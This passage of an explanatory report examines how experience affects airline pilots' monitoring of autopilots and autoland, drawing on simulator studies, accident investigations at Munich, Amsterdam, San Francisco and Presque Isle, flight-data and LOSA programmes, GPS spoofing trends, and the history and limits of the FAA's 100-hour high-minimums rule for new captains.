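With the autopilot on, the pilot flying paid much less attention to the attitude display and more to navigation. The pilot monitoring shifted attention in the same direction rather than compensating. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring and suggests it may explain some accidents that investigators have blamed on inadequate monitoring. In those accidents, both pilots may have been monitoring actively but looking at the same things.

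If two pilots would each overlook a certain sign on one approach in ten, and they check independently, both will overlook it on one approach in a hundred. That rises to one in ten if they always look in the same places at the same times. An experienced colleague therefore protects a newcomer less than it might seem, unless the two pilots divide the checking between them.

Jarvis explains the shift with a model in which attention to something depends on how noticeable it is, how much effort it takes to look at it, how likely it is to show new information and how useful that information would be. When the autopilot is on, the attitude display seldom shows anything that requires action, and pilots gradually learn this. Jarvis therefore considers it unrealistic to tell pilots to watch the instruments as if they were flying by hand.

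If this explanation is right, experience may make pilots less likely to notice a rare autopilot failure. A newcomer who has not yet learned that the attitude display is usually uneventful might look at it more often. Jarvis could not test this because the crews included no newcomers, and the pilots averaged about 5,700 hours on the 737. The experiment recorded where the pilots looked, but it included no faults, so it could not test whether they would have missed one.

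Experienced pilots missed many of the faults in the 1968 FAA study and in the complacency experiments that Gawron reviews.

### Missed mode changes

Flying an aircraft for years does not ensure that a pilot understands its modes or notices when they change. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation, describes an experiment with 20 airline pilots who flew only the 747-400. They made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while researchers tracked their eye movements. At three points, the researchers artificially changed a mode on the display to see whether the pilot would notice. Near the end, the researchers removed the glideslope indication.

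In the experiment, pilots watched the basic flight instruments much more closely than the mode display. They often did not check that the mode they had selected was active, and they often missed automatic changes. Sometimes they looked at a new mode without working out what it meant for the aircraft. These pilots were experienced, so poor knowledge of modes cannot be only a newcomer's problem. The experiment included no newcomers, so it could not measure how much worse they would have done.

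The average time pilots spend looking at each display can hide such lapses. In a paper on eye tracking, Mumaw gives the example of an autothrottle that switches to HOLD mode and stops managing the airspeed. Whether the pilot looked at the display just after the change matters more than how long they looked at it during the flight.

Mumaw's presentation suggests why experience helps less than one might expect. Training for a new aircraft covers only the basics of the automation, and pilots have to learn the rest on the job. This is hard to do on ordinary flights because the displays show little about how the system works, nobody is there to explain it, and the system is so complex that its behaviour can seem inconsistent. Pilots end up with a small set of procedures that work but no overall understanding to help them reason about an unfamiliar situation.

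A new captain might therefore reach 100 hours knowing how to set up a normal approach but not what the autothrottle will do after an unusual sequence of mode changes. Flying more normal approaches may not teach this. Mumaw proposes teaching pilots why each mode exists and when to use it, with practice on a desktop simulator and a discussion afterwards.

### Doubting the automation or the captain

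A pilot may also see evidence that the guidance is wrong and follow it anyway. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false navigation data to simulate the effect of fake satellite signals. In one scenario, the guidance led them towards the wrong one of two parallel runways at Tampa, in weather too poor for them to check by looking outside.

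| Experience | Pilots | Mean time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| No licence yet | 7 | 52 seconds |
| Private licence, some with an instrument rating | 14 | 47 seconds |
| Commercial licence or instructor rating | 9 | 42 seconds |

The more experienced students responded somewhat sooner. Durieux and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but the threshold they used, an F value of 7.71, is for 1 and 4 degrees of freedom, and a test of three groups with 30 pilots in all should have 2 and 27. The evidence on outcomes is stronger, with experience significantly associated with how well the students coped, including whether they were misled by the false data or lost control of the situation (p = 0.005).

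The less experienced students were also more likely to keep relying on the satellite data when other instruments contradicted it. Yet in a questionnaire beforehand, the most experienced tended to express more confidence in satellite navigation. Pilots' stated trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will question it.

Experience helped less with working out the cause. At first, students at every level seemed to blame a failed instrument, and they were about equally likely to look for evidence that fitted their first explanation. One observer made these judgments without a validated method, and Durieux and colleagues treat them as exploratory. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a student who compared the two displays could see the error. Experience might help less on a real flight with convincing false signals.

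This experiment did not involve a captain and a first officer, so it cannot show whether newcomers hesitate to overrule a senior colleague. At Nagoya, the first officer kept pushing on the column while the captain told him to, but the captain was just as mistaken about what pushing would do. That accident alone therefore cannot show whether the first officer kept pushing out of deference or because he shared the captain's misunderstanding.

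A captain who is new to an aircraft type may fly with a first officer who has spent years on it. The first officer might then recognise a problem before the captain, who has the authority to act, but hesitate to speak up.

### Total hours, time on type and recent practice

Recent practice seems to matter more for flying by hand than total career flight hours or time on a particular aircraft type, neither of which shows how much a pilot has flown lately. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups of Airbus pilots from one airline. The airline scheduled nearly all of them at random instead of asking for volunteers, which kept the most confident pilots from selecting themselves. The researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director, so the pilots had to fly an ILS approach by hand.

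| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average total flight hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the previous 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Strayed more than one dot from the path | 7 (26 percent) | 2 (7 percent) |

The captains had more than four times as many flight hours but flew less accurately. The numbers in the last row are small, and the difference there could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07, Fisher's exact test). But the captains' overall deviations from both beams were more than twice as large, and that difference was clearly significant.

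The groups differed in more than recent practice. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew the A340, a much heavier aircraft than the first officers' A320. Their latest simulator sessions had focused on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles*, the study of 126 pilots, partly addresses this by including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was still the best predictor of accuracy, so rank does not explain the result.

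Both studies measured how accurately pilots flew by hand, not whether they noticed an autopilot going wrong. A long-haul captain who is out of practice may still recognise an unsafe approach and order a go-around, but is likely to fly less precisely after taking over. Recent practice may also help pilots notice faults, since the students in Kessel and Wickens' experiment monitored better soon after controlling by hand. However, these studies did not test that in an airliner.

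The pilots who passed the Cessna test averaged 1,896 total hours, compared with 440 for those who failed. They had flown 17 ILS approaches in the previous six months, compared with 13. The gap in total hours may not mean that total hours matter more, because the hours varied so widely that a few very experienced pilots could account for it, and because a larger share of the successful group held an instrument rating. The difference in recent approaches was small compared with the variation among pilots.

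The kind of flying a pilot has done matters as well as the number of hours. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, reports that pilots who have flown light aircraft extensively by hand often have stronger basic flying skills when they move to an automated cockpit. Two airline pilots can have the same total hours and the same hours on type even if only one has this background.

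Experience of failures differs from other flying experience because a pilot can fly for years without encountering one. Two hypothetical captains each have 8,000 total hours and 100 hours in command of their new aircraft type. One flies routes averaging an hour and a half, and the other flies routes averaging nine hours. The last row of the table is based on the rate in Norden's article, five unsuccessful automatic landings out of 725, and on the generous assumption that every landing was automatic.

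| | Short-haul captain | Long-haul captain |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in command on type | 100 | 100 |
| Approaches experienced | About 67 | About 11 |
| Approaches as pilot flying, if the pilots take equal turns | About 33 | 5 or 6 |
| Chance of having met at least one unsuccessful automatic landing | 37 percent | 7 percent |

After the same number of hours, the short-haul captain has seen six times as many approaches and probably has a much better sense of what a normal one looks like. But even this captain has probably never seen an automatic landing go wrong on the new type. Pilots have to get most of their experience with such failures in a simulator. If the long-haul captain has practised a wide range of unexpected faults there, and the short-haul captain only a few familiar ones, the long-haul captain may be better prepared when the autopilot fails.

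## Accident reports and records of ordinary flights

Investigators usually publish each pilot's hours on the aircraft type, so accident reports offer some evidence on whether pilots new to a type are more likely to miss signs that an approach is going wrong. Four well-known cases involved different faults: a disturbed localizer beam, a failed radio altimeter, an autothrottle that had stopped controlling the speed, and a localizer beam that led to one side of the runway. Measuring how often crews catch the same faults requires records of ordinary flights, because investigators seldom hear about flights that ended normally.

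### Munich, 2011: a disturbed beam

On 3 November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 landed automatically at Munich, ran off the left side of the runway, came back across it and stopped in the grass on the right. Nobody was hurt. According to the BFU, the captain was an instructor with 12,416 flight hours, 4,712 of them on the 777. The copilot had 3,681 hours, all on the 777.

The cloud base was 300 feet and the visibility two kilometres. This was good enough for Category I approaches, so controllers had stopped leaving the larger gaps between aircraft that protect the ILS beams in worse weather. They let a smaller airliner take off from partway along the runway, ahead of the 777. The smaller aircraft was still unusually low as it flew towards the localizer antenna beyond the far end, and it distorted the beam just as the 777 was about to land.

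| Seconds from touchdown | What happened |
|---|---|
| −14 | At about 110 feet, the 777 starts to receive an irregular localizer signal |
| −6 | At about 30 feet, the signal shows a growing deviation to the right, and the autopilot begins to bank left |
| 0 | The left main wheels touch down |
| +2 | The captain starts pushing the right rudder pedal |
| +7 | The copilot pushes too, and the aircraft leaves the runway |
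| +10 | The force on the pedals disconnects the autopilot |
| +12 | The aircraft is about 40 metres left of the centreline, its furthest point |

No warning came on, because all three of the aircraft's receivers picked up the same distorted signal. The disturbance was also too short for the ground monitors to register. The crew's first cue was the slight bank to the left, about six seconds before touchdown.

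The captain tried to start an automatic go-around by pressing the switches on the thrust levers. On the 777, those switches stop working once a main wheel has touched down and the landing gear is within two feet of the ground. The captain apparently pressed them just as the left wheels touched, and nothing happened. Neither pilot then pressed the autopilot disconnect button. The autopilot kept following the false beam, and the pilots' rudder inputs had no effect until they pushed hard enough to disconnect the autopilot. By then they were applying full rudder, and the aircraft swung about 40 degrees to the right.

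Both pilots were slow to see what the aircraft was doing, although the BFU considered them sufficiently familiar with the go-around procedure. Low time on type does not explain this. They probably lacked practice with a go-around that fails at the moment of touchdown, which a pilot can easily fly thousands of hours without encountering. The airline afterwards improved its simulator training on go-arounds after touchdown and on localizer deviations below 50 feet.

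The airline's manuals required crews to guard the controls whenever the beams were unprotected, and to be ready to disengage the autopilot. The BFU found that the captain did not disengage it in time because he had prepared for an automatic go-around. Guarding the controls is of limited use if the pilot still plans to rely on the autopilot.

AVweb's *Autoland Runway Excursion Blamed On Pilots* presents the incident as the crew's fault. The BFU listed their decision to land automatically among the immediate causes, but it also called the decision understandable. It identified the systemic cause as the airline's operations manual, which recommended an automatic landing whenever the cloud base was 500 feet or lower or the visibility was two kilometres or less, without requiring crews to consider whether anyone was protecting the beam. The crew had not told the controller that they planned to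 land automatically. The air traffic service said that if they had, the controller would have held the other aircraft back.

### Amsterdam, 2009: a failed radio altimeter

Turkish Airlines flight 1951 crashed about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam on 25 February 2009, killing nine of the 135 people on board, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) gives the pilots' experience as follows.

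| Pilot | Total hours | Hours on the 737 |
|---|---|---|
| Captain, instructing | About 17,000 | About 10,885 |
| First officer, pilot flying, in training | About 4,146 | About 44 |
| Safety pilot, observing from behind | 2,126 | About 720 |

In flight, the left-hand radio altimeter read −8 feet but sent no fault signal. The autothrottle used that reading and closed the throttles, as it would just before touchdown. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which worked, so it kept following the glideslope and raised the nose as the aircraft slowed.

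The crew had several chances to notice. The times below count back from the stall warning.

| Seconds before the stall warning | Cue | What the crew were doing |
|---|---|---|
| About 98 | The autothrottle mode changes to RETARD | Selecting a steeper descent |
| 71 | The safety pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure | The captain acknowledges it and then calls the tower |
| About 40 | Thrust stays at idle when it should increase | Setting landing flap and the final speed |
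| 24 | The speed drops below the selected 144 knots | Reading the landing checklist |
| About 15 | The nose rises above its usual angle | Still reading the checklist |
| 9 | The box around the airspeed turns amber and flashes | Finishing the checklist and warning the cabin crew |

For most of that time nothing looked wrong. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway so close in that it was above the glideslope when it met the localizer beam. The crew therefore wanted to descend and slow down, and idle thrust did both. The Board points out that to realise anything was wrong, they would have had to notice that something had failed to change. Vreuls and colleagues found the same difficulty with passive failures.

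The airline's rules required a go-around anyway. At 1,000 feet in cloud, the flaps were not fully set, the thrust was too low, the speed was too high and the checklist was unfinished, and any one of these was reason enough. The captain called "thousand", the first officer replied "check", and they continued the approach.

When the stall warning began at about 460 feet, someone, probably the first officer, pushed the thrust levers forward within a second. The captain took control, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but nobody applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at 400 to 450 feet, and it needed 500 to 800 feet to recover. Simulator tests showed that full thrust immediately after the warning would have saved it.

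The first officer was very new to the 737, which seems to have contributed to the accident mainly through its effect on the captain, who was teaching as well as supervising on this training flight. The captain probably made some of the first officer's selections himself during the rushed descent, and then went through the whole checklist when someone needed to be watching the speed. The other two pilots did not question the decision to continue.

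But the captain, who had 250 times as many hours on the type, also missed the falling speed, as did the safety pilot, whose job was to catch what the others overlooked. The newcomer may even have had an advantage in the recovery, because he had qualified on the 737 only two months earlier and that training included stall recovery. The captain had probably not practised it since his own type training about 13 years before, because the airline's recurrent training did not cover it.

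The first officer on this flight lacked the experience required for a Category II or III approach, so the crew flew a Category I approach. The experience requirement kept an inexperienced pilot from flying approaches with the lowest minimums, but it could not protect against a fault that was just as dangerous on an ordinary approach.

The Board blamed the crew's monitoring and recovery as well as the faulty altimeter. Early press coverage had attributed the crash to the altimeter alone. DW's *Authorities Cite Faulty Altimeter as Cause of Amsterdam Plane Crash* reports the view of a Turkish pilots' representative that the crew could have done nothing to prevent it. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the Board had left out or toned down criticism of Boeing under pressure from the company and US officials. In its published report, the Board does call the autothrottle design unsafe and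 argues that Boeing should have recognised a safety problem in 2004.

### San Francisco, 2013: an autothrottle in the wrong mode

Asiana Airlines flight 214 hit a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The weather was clear, and the crew were flying a visual approach because the glideslope transmitter was out of service. The pilot flying was a captain in training on the Boeing 777, with nearly 10,000 flight hours but fewer than 45 on the type. The instructor beside him had over 12,000 hours, about 3,200 of them on the 777, and was supervising a trainee for the first time. A relief first officer sat behind them.

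The approach began too high. Code7700's *case study asiana airlines 214* describes how mistakes with the automation then took the aircraft higher still. The trainee selected a mode that made the aircraft start climbing towards the altitude set for a go-around. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, the mode from Mumaw's example that does not control airspeed.

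The engines were at idle for more than a minute before the crash. At 500 feet, about 35 seconds before the crash, the speed was close to the 137-knot target and the lights beside the runway showed the aircraft near the right path. The Flight Safety Foundation calls these indications deceptive because the speed was falling quickly and the aircraft was about to sink below the path. The idle thrust and the high rate of descent were the better clues, and either one meant that the approach was unstable.

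A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and a few seconds later the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. A pilot called for a go-around 1.5 seconds before the aircraft struck the seawall at 106 knots, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*. By the time the crew recognised that they had to go around, the aircraft could no longer climb away.

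Inexperience with the aircraft type probably contributed more directly here than at Amsterdam. The trainee believed the autothrottle would keep the speed from falling too low, perhaps because he had come from the Airbus A320, which adds thrust automatically when it gets too slow. The captain at Nagoya may also have relied on a habit from another type. But the instructor, who had thousands of hours on the 777, also failed to notice in time that nothing was controlling the speed.

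According to the NTSB, the Asiana pilots unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control. The automatic throttle was still on, which made the mistake harder to spot. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) incorrectly reported that the pilots "inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle". The NTSB blamed the crew's handling and monitoring, but the first contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not described well enough. It also listed the instructor's inadequate supervision and the crew's fatigue.

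### Presque Isle, 2019: a misaligned beam

CommutAir flight 4933, an Embraer 145 flying for United Express, came down in snow between the runway and a taxiway at Presque Isle, Maine, on 4 March 2019. Nobody died. Snow had built up around the localizer antenna and shifted the beam about 200 feet to the right, so an aircraft that kept the pointer centred would miss the runway.

The crew had little reason to doubt the beam from their instruments, so their main check was the view outside. They had already gone around once because they could not see the runway. On the second attempt, the captain, who was monitoring, reported the runway in sight. The first officer could not see it yet and continued to follow the flight director. At a typical decision height of 200 feet, about 16 seconds from the ground, the rules required them to go around unless they had positively identified the runway.

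Although the beam was faulty, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to keep descending without identifying the runway. It attributed that decision to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret what one sees as what one expects. The first officer's fatigue made the bias worse. The captain's check should have exposed the error but seemed to confirm that the beam was right. The agency did not list low experience on the Embraer as a cause.

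Some of the airline's other pilots had noticed the misalignment before the accident but not reported it to the company or air traffic control. The NTSB counted this as a contributing factor too. If those pilots had reported it, the crew of flight 4933 could have learned about the fault before takeoff.

### What the four cases show about newcomers

In two of the four cases, the pilot flying had fewer than 45 hours on the type. Whether this suggests a higher risk depends on how often such pilots are at the controls on flights that end safely. If they flew 2 percent of approaches and had half of all accidents, their risk would be much higher than other pilots', but if they flew half of all approaches, the same share of accidents would show no extra risk. Accident reports do not include the share of approaches these pilots fly, and these four cases are not a random sample.

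The two newcomers were also flying with instructors. Instructors have to teach on top of their normal flight duties, so a high accident rate on training flights could reflect their divided attention as well as the trainees' inexperience. These instructors wanted the trainees to do things for themselves, which makes it harder to judge when to step in.

The cases are more informative about experienced colleagues. In all four, the other pilot missed the problem or responded too late. The captains at Munich and Amsterdam and the instructor at San Francisco each had over 3,000 hours on the type. An experienced colleague may still be some protection, because when the colleague catches the problem, there is usually no accident to investigate.

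### Crews who caught the same fault

The Amsterdam investigation is unusual because the Dutch Safety Board also looked for crews who had survived the same fault. It found two on the same aircraft in the two days before the crash.

At London Heathrow on 23 February, the crew had two autopilots engaged. At 500 feet, the faulty reading caused a disagreement between the altimeters, which disconnected both autopilots and alerted the pilots. The faulty reading also made the autothrottle close the throttles. The crew disconnected the autothrottle after four seconds and landed safely. At Amsterdam, the crew had tried and failed to engage a second autopilot, so their single autopilot stayed connected and they received no such alert.

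The flight to Damascus the next day was more like the accident. Only one autopilot was on, and the autothrottle stayed in the wrong mode for 94 seconds. The speed fell 16 knots below the selected value before the throttles moved forward. The crew disconnected the autothrottle, later switched it back on, and had to disconnect it again when it closed the throttles a second time. They were at about 1,400 feet when the speed was lowest, which gave them far more room to recover than the Amsterdam crew had at 460 feet.

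In four more cases between April and September 2009, the crews took control of the throttles within ten seconds, and the speed never fell more than 4 knots below the target. They did much better than the crews at Damascus and Amsterdam. But Boeing had warned airlines about the fault in March, so these crews may have known what to look for. If so, the comparison suggests that a specific warning can help more than general experience does. Six cases are too few to be sure, and the faults did not occur at the same height or under the same workload.

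### Why reports miss most successful interventions

Neither crew on the two earlier flights reported the fault. They told investigators this was because it had not recurred on the flight home and nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Flight recorders show how much information was missing because the crews did not report the fault.

| Source | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Recorder data from the accident aircraft's last 1,143 flights | The two altimeters disagreed on 148 flights, about one in eight |
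| Turkish Airlines crews' safety reports in 2008 | 550 reports, none about radio altimeters or an unexpected RETARD mode |
| Pilots at another airline, on one aircraft | 4 reports of autopilots disconnecting on approach |
| Flight data from that same aircraft | 17 more comparable events |

The second airline's pilots had reported only about a fifth of the events. The airline said the crews had not noticed the other 17. So a missing report may mean that the pilots dealt with the fault and gave it no further thought, or that they never noticed it.

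When crews dealt with the fault without reporting it, it looked less serious than it was. Boeing knew of 12 cases from 1999 to 2008 in which a false height had triggered the RETARD mode. It reviewed two in 2004 and concluded that there was no safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. The missing reports left Boeing with less evidence that its safety case depended on crews.

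A fault's rate also depends on which flying hours are counted. Over all the hours the 737 fleet had flown, 12 cases gave a rate far below the level that called for action. But the RETARD mode can close the throttles only during the approach, a small part of each flight, so the Board suggested calculating such risks over the time in which the fault can do harm.

Voluntary reporting systems are valuable because pilots use them to describe what they saw and thought. The largest in the United States is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. It keeps pilots' identities confidential and offers them limited protection from penalties. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens. Pilots are more likely to report an event that broke a rule or frightened them than a wrong automation mode that they corrected in two seconds.

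### How often crews continue an unstable approach

Most large airlines routinely analyse data from their aircraft's recorders. Software flags every approach that falls outside the limits for a stable one. The data also include the total number of approaches, which is missing from accident and incident reports and is needed to calculate how often approaches are unstable.

The best-known figures come from the Flight Safety Foundation's 2017 study of go-around decisions. About 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable, and crews went around on only about 3 percent of those. In 10,000 approaches, 350 to 400 would be unstable, and crews would go around on 10 to 12 of those.

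Nearly all of the others end in a safe landing, so the figures do not mean that 97 percent of these crews were in serious danger. Some approaches are unstable only because the speed is slightly high at 1,000 feet, and it may be back within limits by 700. But crews learn from every safe landing that continuing works. Research cited by the Dutch Safety Board suggests that crews keep judging whether the landing still looks possible and seldom apply the formal limits at the set height. In these judgments, early signs that all is well tend to outweigh later, weaker signs of trouble.

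A go-around rate can be low because crews continue despite a problem they know about or because they do not notice the problem. At 1,000 feet, the Amsterdam crew knew that their checklist was unfinished and decided to continue, but they apparently did not know that the thrust would stay at idle. A flight-data program would flag both problems on the same approach without showing which one the crew had noticed. More reminders to follow the go-around rule might help when crews knowingly continue, but crews who miss a problem need a better display or alert.

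The foundation's project also surveyed pilots about unstable approaches they remembered, to find out what they had been thinking. Those who had continued the approach reported less awareness of their situation and less discussion with their colleague than those who had gone around. This fits the accident reports, but the pilots already knew how each approach had ended, and they could not describe unstable approaches they had never noticed.

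Recorders also do not register some of the faults in this section. At Presque Isle, the recorder would have shown a well-centred approach until the aircraft reached the ground. To find the fault, an analyst would have had to compare the aircraft's track with a map of the runway.

### Observers in the cockpit

A cockpit observer can see some of what a flight recorder misses. In a line operations safety audit, or LOSA, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on normal flights and writes down the problems they face, the errors they make and how they deal with both. Researchers at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s, and ICAO later endorsed it. The airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer records.

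Unlike an accident investigation, an audit includes successes. An observer can record that the pilot monitoring called out a wrong mode and the pilot flying corrected it within seconds. Pilots would rarely report this voluntarily, and on a recorder it might look like an ordinary mode change. LOSA can also show whether crews make the required callouts. Turkish Airlines' written procedures required pilots to call out mode changes, but interviews after the accident showed that one group of 737 pilots did so and another only checked the display silently. The airline's own audits in the ten years before the crash, including about 62 a year on the flight deck, had raised no concerns about whether crews followed procedures.

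That result also shows how an observer can miss a problem. Pilots may follow procedures more carefully when someone is watching. An observer can hear a callout but cannot tell whether a silent pilot has read the display. The observer may also miss the same subtle fault as the crew.

Rare failures are even harder to study with LOSA. At the rate in Norden's article, 300 automatic landings would include about two unsuccessful ones. Pilots land most flights by hand, so an audit of 300 flights would probably include no unsuccessful automatic landings. LOSA is therefore better for measuring everyday monitoring habits than for showing how crews respond when an autopilot fails.

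### False satellite signals

Interference with satellite navigation now gives many crews on ordinary flights false information. Jamming overpowers the satellite signals, so the aircraft loses its satellite position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, which may lead the aircraft to calculate a wrong position without detecting a fault. Most interference comes from military activity around conflict zones, including the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea and the Baltic.

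OPSGROUP, a network of pilots and flight operations staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. The airline association IATA reported that losses of satellite signal increased by 220 percent between 2021 and 2024. The two measures are not comparable, because OPSGROUP counted flights with false positions and IATA counted losses of signal.

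An autopilot following an ILS beam can still reach the runway during GPS spoofing, because spoofing does not affect the beam. But the false position can spread to the navigation computer, moving map, clock and terrain warning system, and some of these may stay wrong after the aircraft leaves the affected area. A crew checking the beam against the map could then see a mismatch and wrongly doubt the beam. On a satellite-guided approach, the false signal can also affect the aircraft's path.

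These counts measure exposure to spoofing far better than any accident report could, but they do not show how many crews noticed the false position, how long they took to notice or what they did next. In the experiment by Durieux and colleagues, the more experienced student pilots were better at questioning false satellite data. Airline pilots who regularly fly through affected areas may learn to recognise spoofing quickly, but they may also learn to distrust terrain warnings, since spoofing often causes false ones. After dozens of false warnings, they may respond to a real one more slowly than a newcomer would.

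## Experience rules for airline pilots

A US airline captain who moves to a new aircraft type has stricter weather limits for landing than captains who already know the aircraft. Pilots call such a captain a high-minimums captain. The restriction is separate from the rule that generally requires US airline pilots to have 1,500 total flight hours. It depends on hours flown in the new type, so even a captain with 15,000 total hours starts from zero.

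### The 100-hour rule

The eCFR's *Landing weather minimums* (1968), the current text of rule 121.652, sets higher landing minimums for captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of the type on airline flights. Hours as a first officer do not count. These captains must add 100 feet to the decision height and half a mile to the visibility, and their minimums cannot be lower than 300 feet and one mile. They may not use Category II minimums, and the 300-foot floor also rules out Category III.

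On a typical ILS approach, minimums of 200 feet and half a mile therefore become 300 feet and one mile. At 300 feet on a three-degree glideslope, the aircraft is about 4,700 feet from the start of the runway, which is less than a mile (5,280 feet). Even in the worst weather the rule allows, the new captain should be able to see the runway itself when deciding whether to land. At 200 feet, the start of the runway is about 2,800 feet away, slightly more than half a mile, and an experienced captain may see only the approach lights. The new captain also has about 24 seconds before reaching the ground, compared with 16 from 200 feet. The comparison is approximate because the view down from a cockpit can be worse than the visibility that instruments measure on the ground.

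A captain with at least 100 hours in command of another aircraft type on airline flights can replace up to 50 of the required hours with landings, one landing for each hour.

| Hours in command of another type | Hours in command on the new type | Landings on the new type | Total that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 55 | 45 | 100 | Ordinary minimums |
| 100 or more | 40 | 60 | 90 | Needs 10 more hours |
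| None | 55 | 45 | 55 | Needs 45 more hours |

The captain in the second row has more landings than the one in the first, but the last ten do not count.

Captains can satisfy the rule with very different amounts of practice. Suppose two captains have commanded another type, make half the landings on their flights and count only those. The one who flies 90-minute routes reaches the total after 50 flights, with 75 hours and 25 landings. The one who flies nine-hour routes reaches it after 11 flights, with 99 hours and five or six landings. The landing credit reduces the hours the short-haul captain needs, but it doesn't require the long-haul captain to fly more approaches.

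### Why the FAA chose 100 hours

The limit began as a standard condition in the documents that authorised each scheduled airline's operations. However, a company check pilot, who tests the airline's other pilots, could approve a captain for the ordinary minimums before the 100 hours were up. The Federal Aviation Agency's *IFR Landing Minimums for Pilots With Less Than 100 Hours* (1960) proposed ending these early approvals and applying one standard to all airlines. The agency, which later became the Federal Aviation Administration, argued that flying with higher minimums gave a captain a reasonable period to adjust to new equipment.

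The Federal Aviation Agency's final rule, *IFR Landing Minimums for Pilots With Less Than 100 Hours* (1961), explains that the waivers were flawed because airlines varied widely in how they decided that a captain was ready, and some had approved captains after only a small fraction of the 100 hours. The airlines thought the existing system was basically sound, but most commenters opposed giving check pilots this discretion.

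The agency argued mainly that an approach to the lowest minimums requires "the highest degree of pilot familiarity with the airplane", meaning its controls, instruments and performance. It considered 100 hours in command necessary to reach that level, but neither document presents data on accidents or errors by new captains, or gives a reason for choosing 100 hours over 50 or 200.

Some commenters wanted credit for previous experience, overall proficiency, knowledge of the airport, or approaches and landings in the new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Agency saw merit in these suggestions but feared that so many factors, all hard to convert into hours, would weaken the rule. It chose hours partly because they were easy to count and left airlines little room for generous interpretation.

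Seven years later, in the amendment that created the present rule, the FAA (1968) accepted a substitute it had earlier rejected and let landings replace up to half of the hours, because pilots on short routes gain experience sooner than pilots on long ones. It excluded first-time airline captains from this option after several commenters objected that these captains had to learn the duties of command as well as a new aircraft. At the request of the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, it also spelled out the floor of 300 feet and one mile and the ban on Category II minimums.

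Several commenters suggested counting instrument approaches instead of hours or landings. This would have tracked practice at instrument flying more closely, since a landing in clear weather does little to prepare a pilot to follow a glideslope in cloud. The FAA replied that the idea was beyond the scope of its proposal, and the current rule still does not count approaches.

### Whether autoland makes up for inexperience

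The reasoning of the 1960s was about how well a captain knew the aircraft. It did not distinguish between knowing how to land the aircraft and knowing when its automatic system was about to land it badly, a distinction that autoland makes important.

One side of the dispute argues that autoland removes much of the need for experience. The hardest part of a low-visibility landing by hand is the end, when the pilot looks up from the instruments, finds the runway, corrects for the wind and judges the flare in an aircraft that may still feel unfamiliar. The automatic system flies this part the same way no matter how many hours the captain has. On this view, it makes little sense to let a new captain land by hand with 300 feet and one mile but forbid an automatic landing in slightly worse weather.

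The other side replies that the captain's job is to supervise the system, and that this also takes experience. A captain new to the aircraft may not know the normal thrust and nose angle, or what the autothrottle does in a particular mode. If the system fails, they have to fly an unfamiliar aircraft by hand with almost no time to get used to it. Captains who often use autoland also get less practice landing by hand.

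Higher minimums help with some of these problems much more than others.

| Problem | What minimums of 300 feet and one mile add |
|---|---|
| The captain has to land an unfamiliar aircraft by hand | An earlier view of the runway and about eight more seconds to line up |
| The localizer beam leads to one side of the runway, as at Presque Isle | A chance to see the error sooner and go around from a greater height |
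| The autopilots disengage just above the runway | A better view outside while taking over |
| The autothrottle closes the throttles too early, as at Amsterdam | Little or nothing, since the stall warning there began at about 460 feet |

The rule mainly gives a new captain a better view near the ground. It does little for faults that develop higher up, because above 300 feet a new captain supervises the same autopilot as everyone else. The two accidents in which the pilot flying had fewer than 45 hours on the type, at Amsterdam and San Francisco, both began with a loss of speed above that height. San Francisco had clear weather, so no landing minimum would have made a difference.

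The rule also does not stop a new captain from landing automatically in better weather. A captain with one hour in command could have made the Singapore Airlines landing at Munich under this rule, because the cloud base was 300 feet and the visibility about a mile and a quarter. US controllers would have had to protect the ILS beam in that weather, but they do not have to in good weather, when a new captain is most likely to practise automatic landings.

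The case for relaxing the rule is also much stronger for fail-operational autoland than for fail-passive autoland. A fail-operational system can finish the landing after a single fault below its alert height, whereas a fail-passive one may leave the pilot to take over just above the runway.

Supervising automated flight requires experience, but in 100 hours of ordinary flying, a captain mostly learns what a normal approach looks like and how the aircraft feels with the autopilot off. A captain is unlikely to see an automatic landing fail in that time, so captains have to practice handling failures in the simulator.

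### Exemptions from the rule

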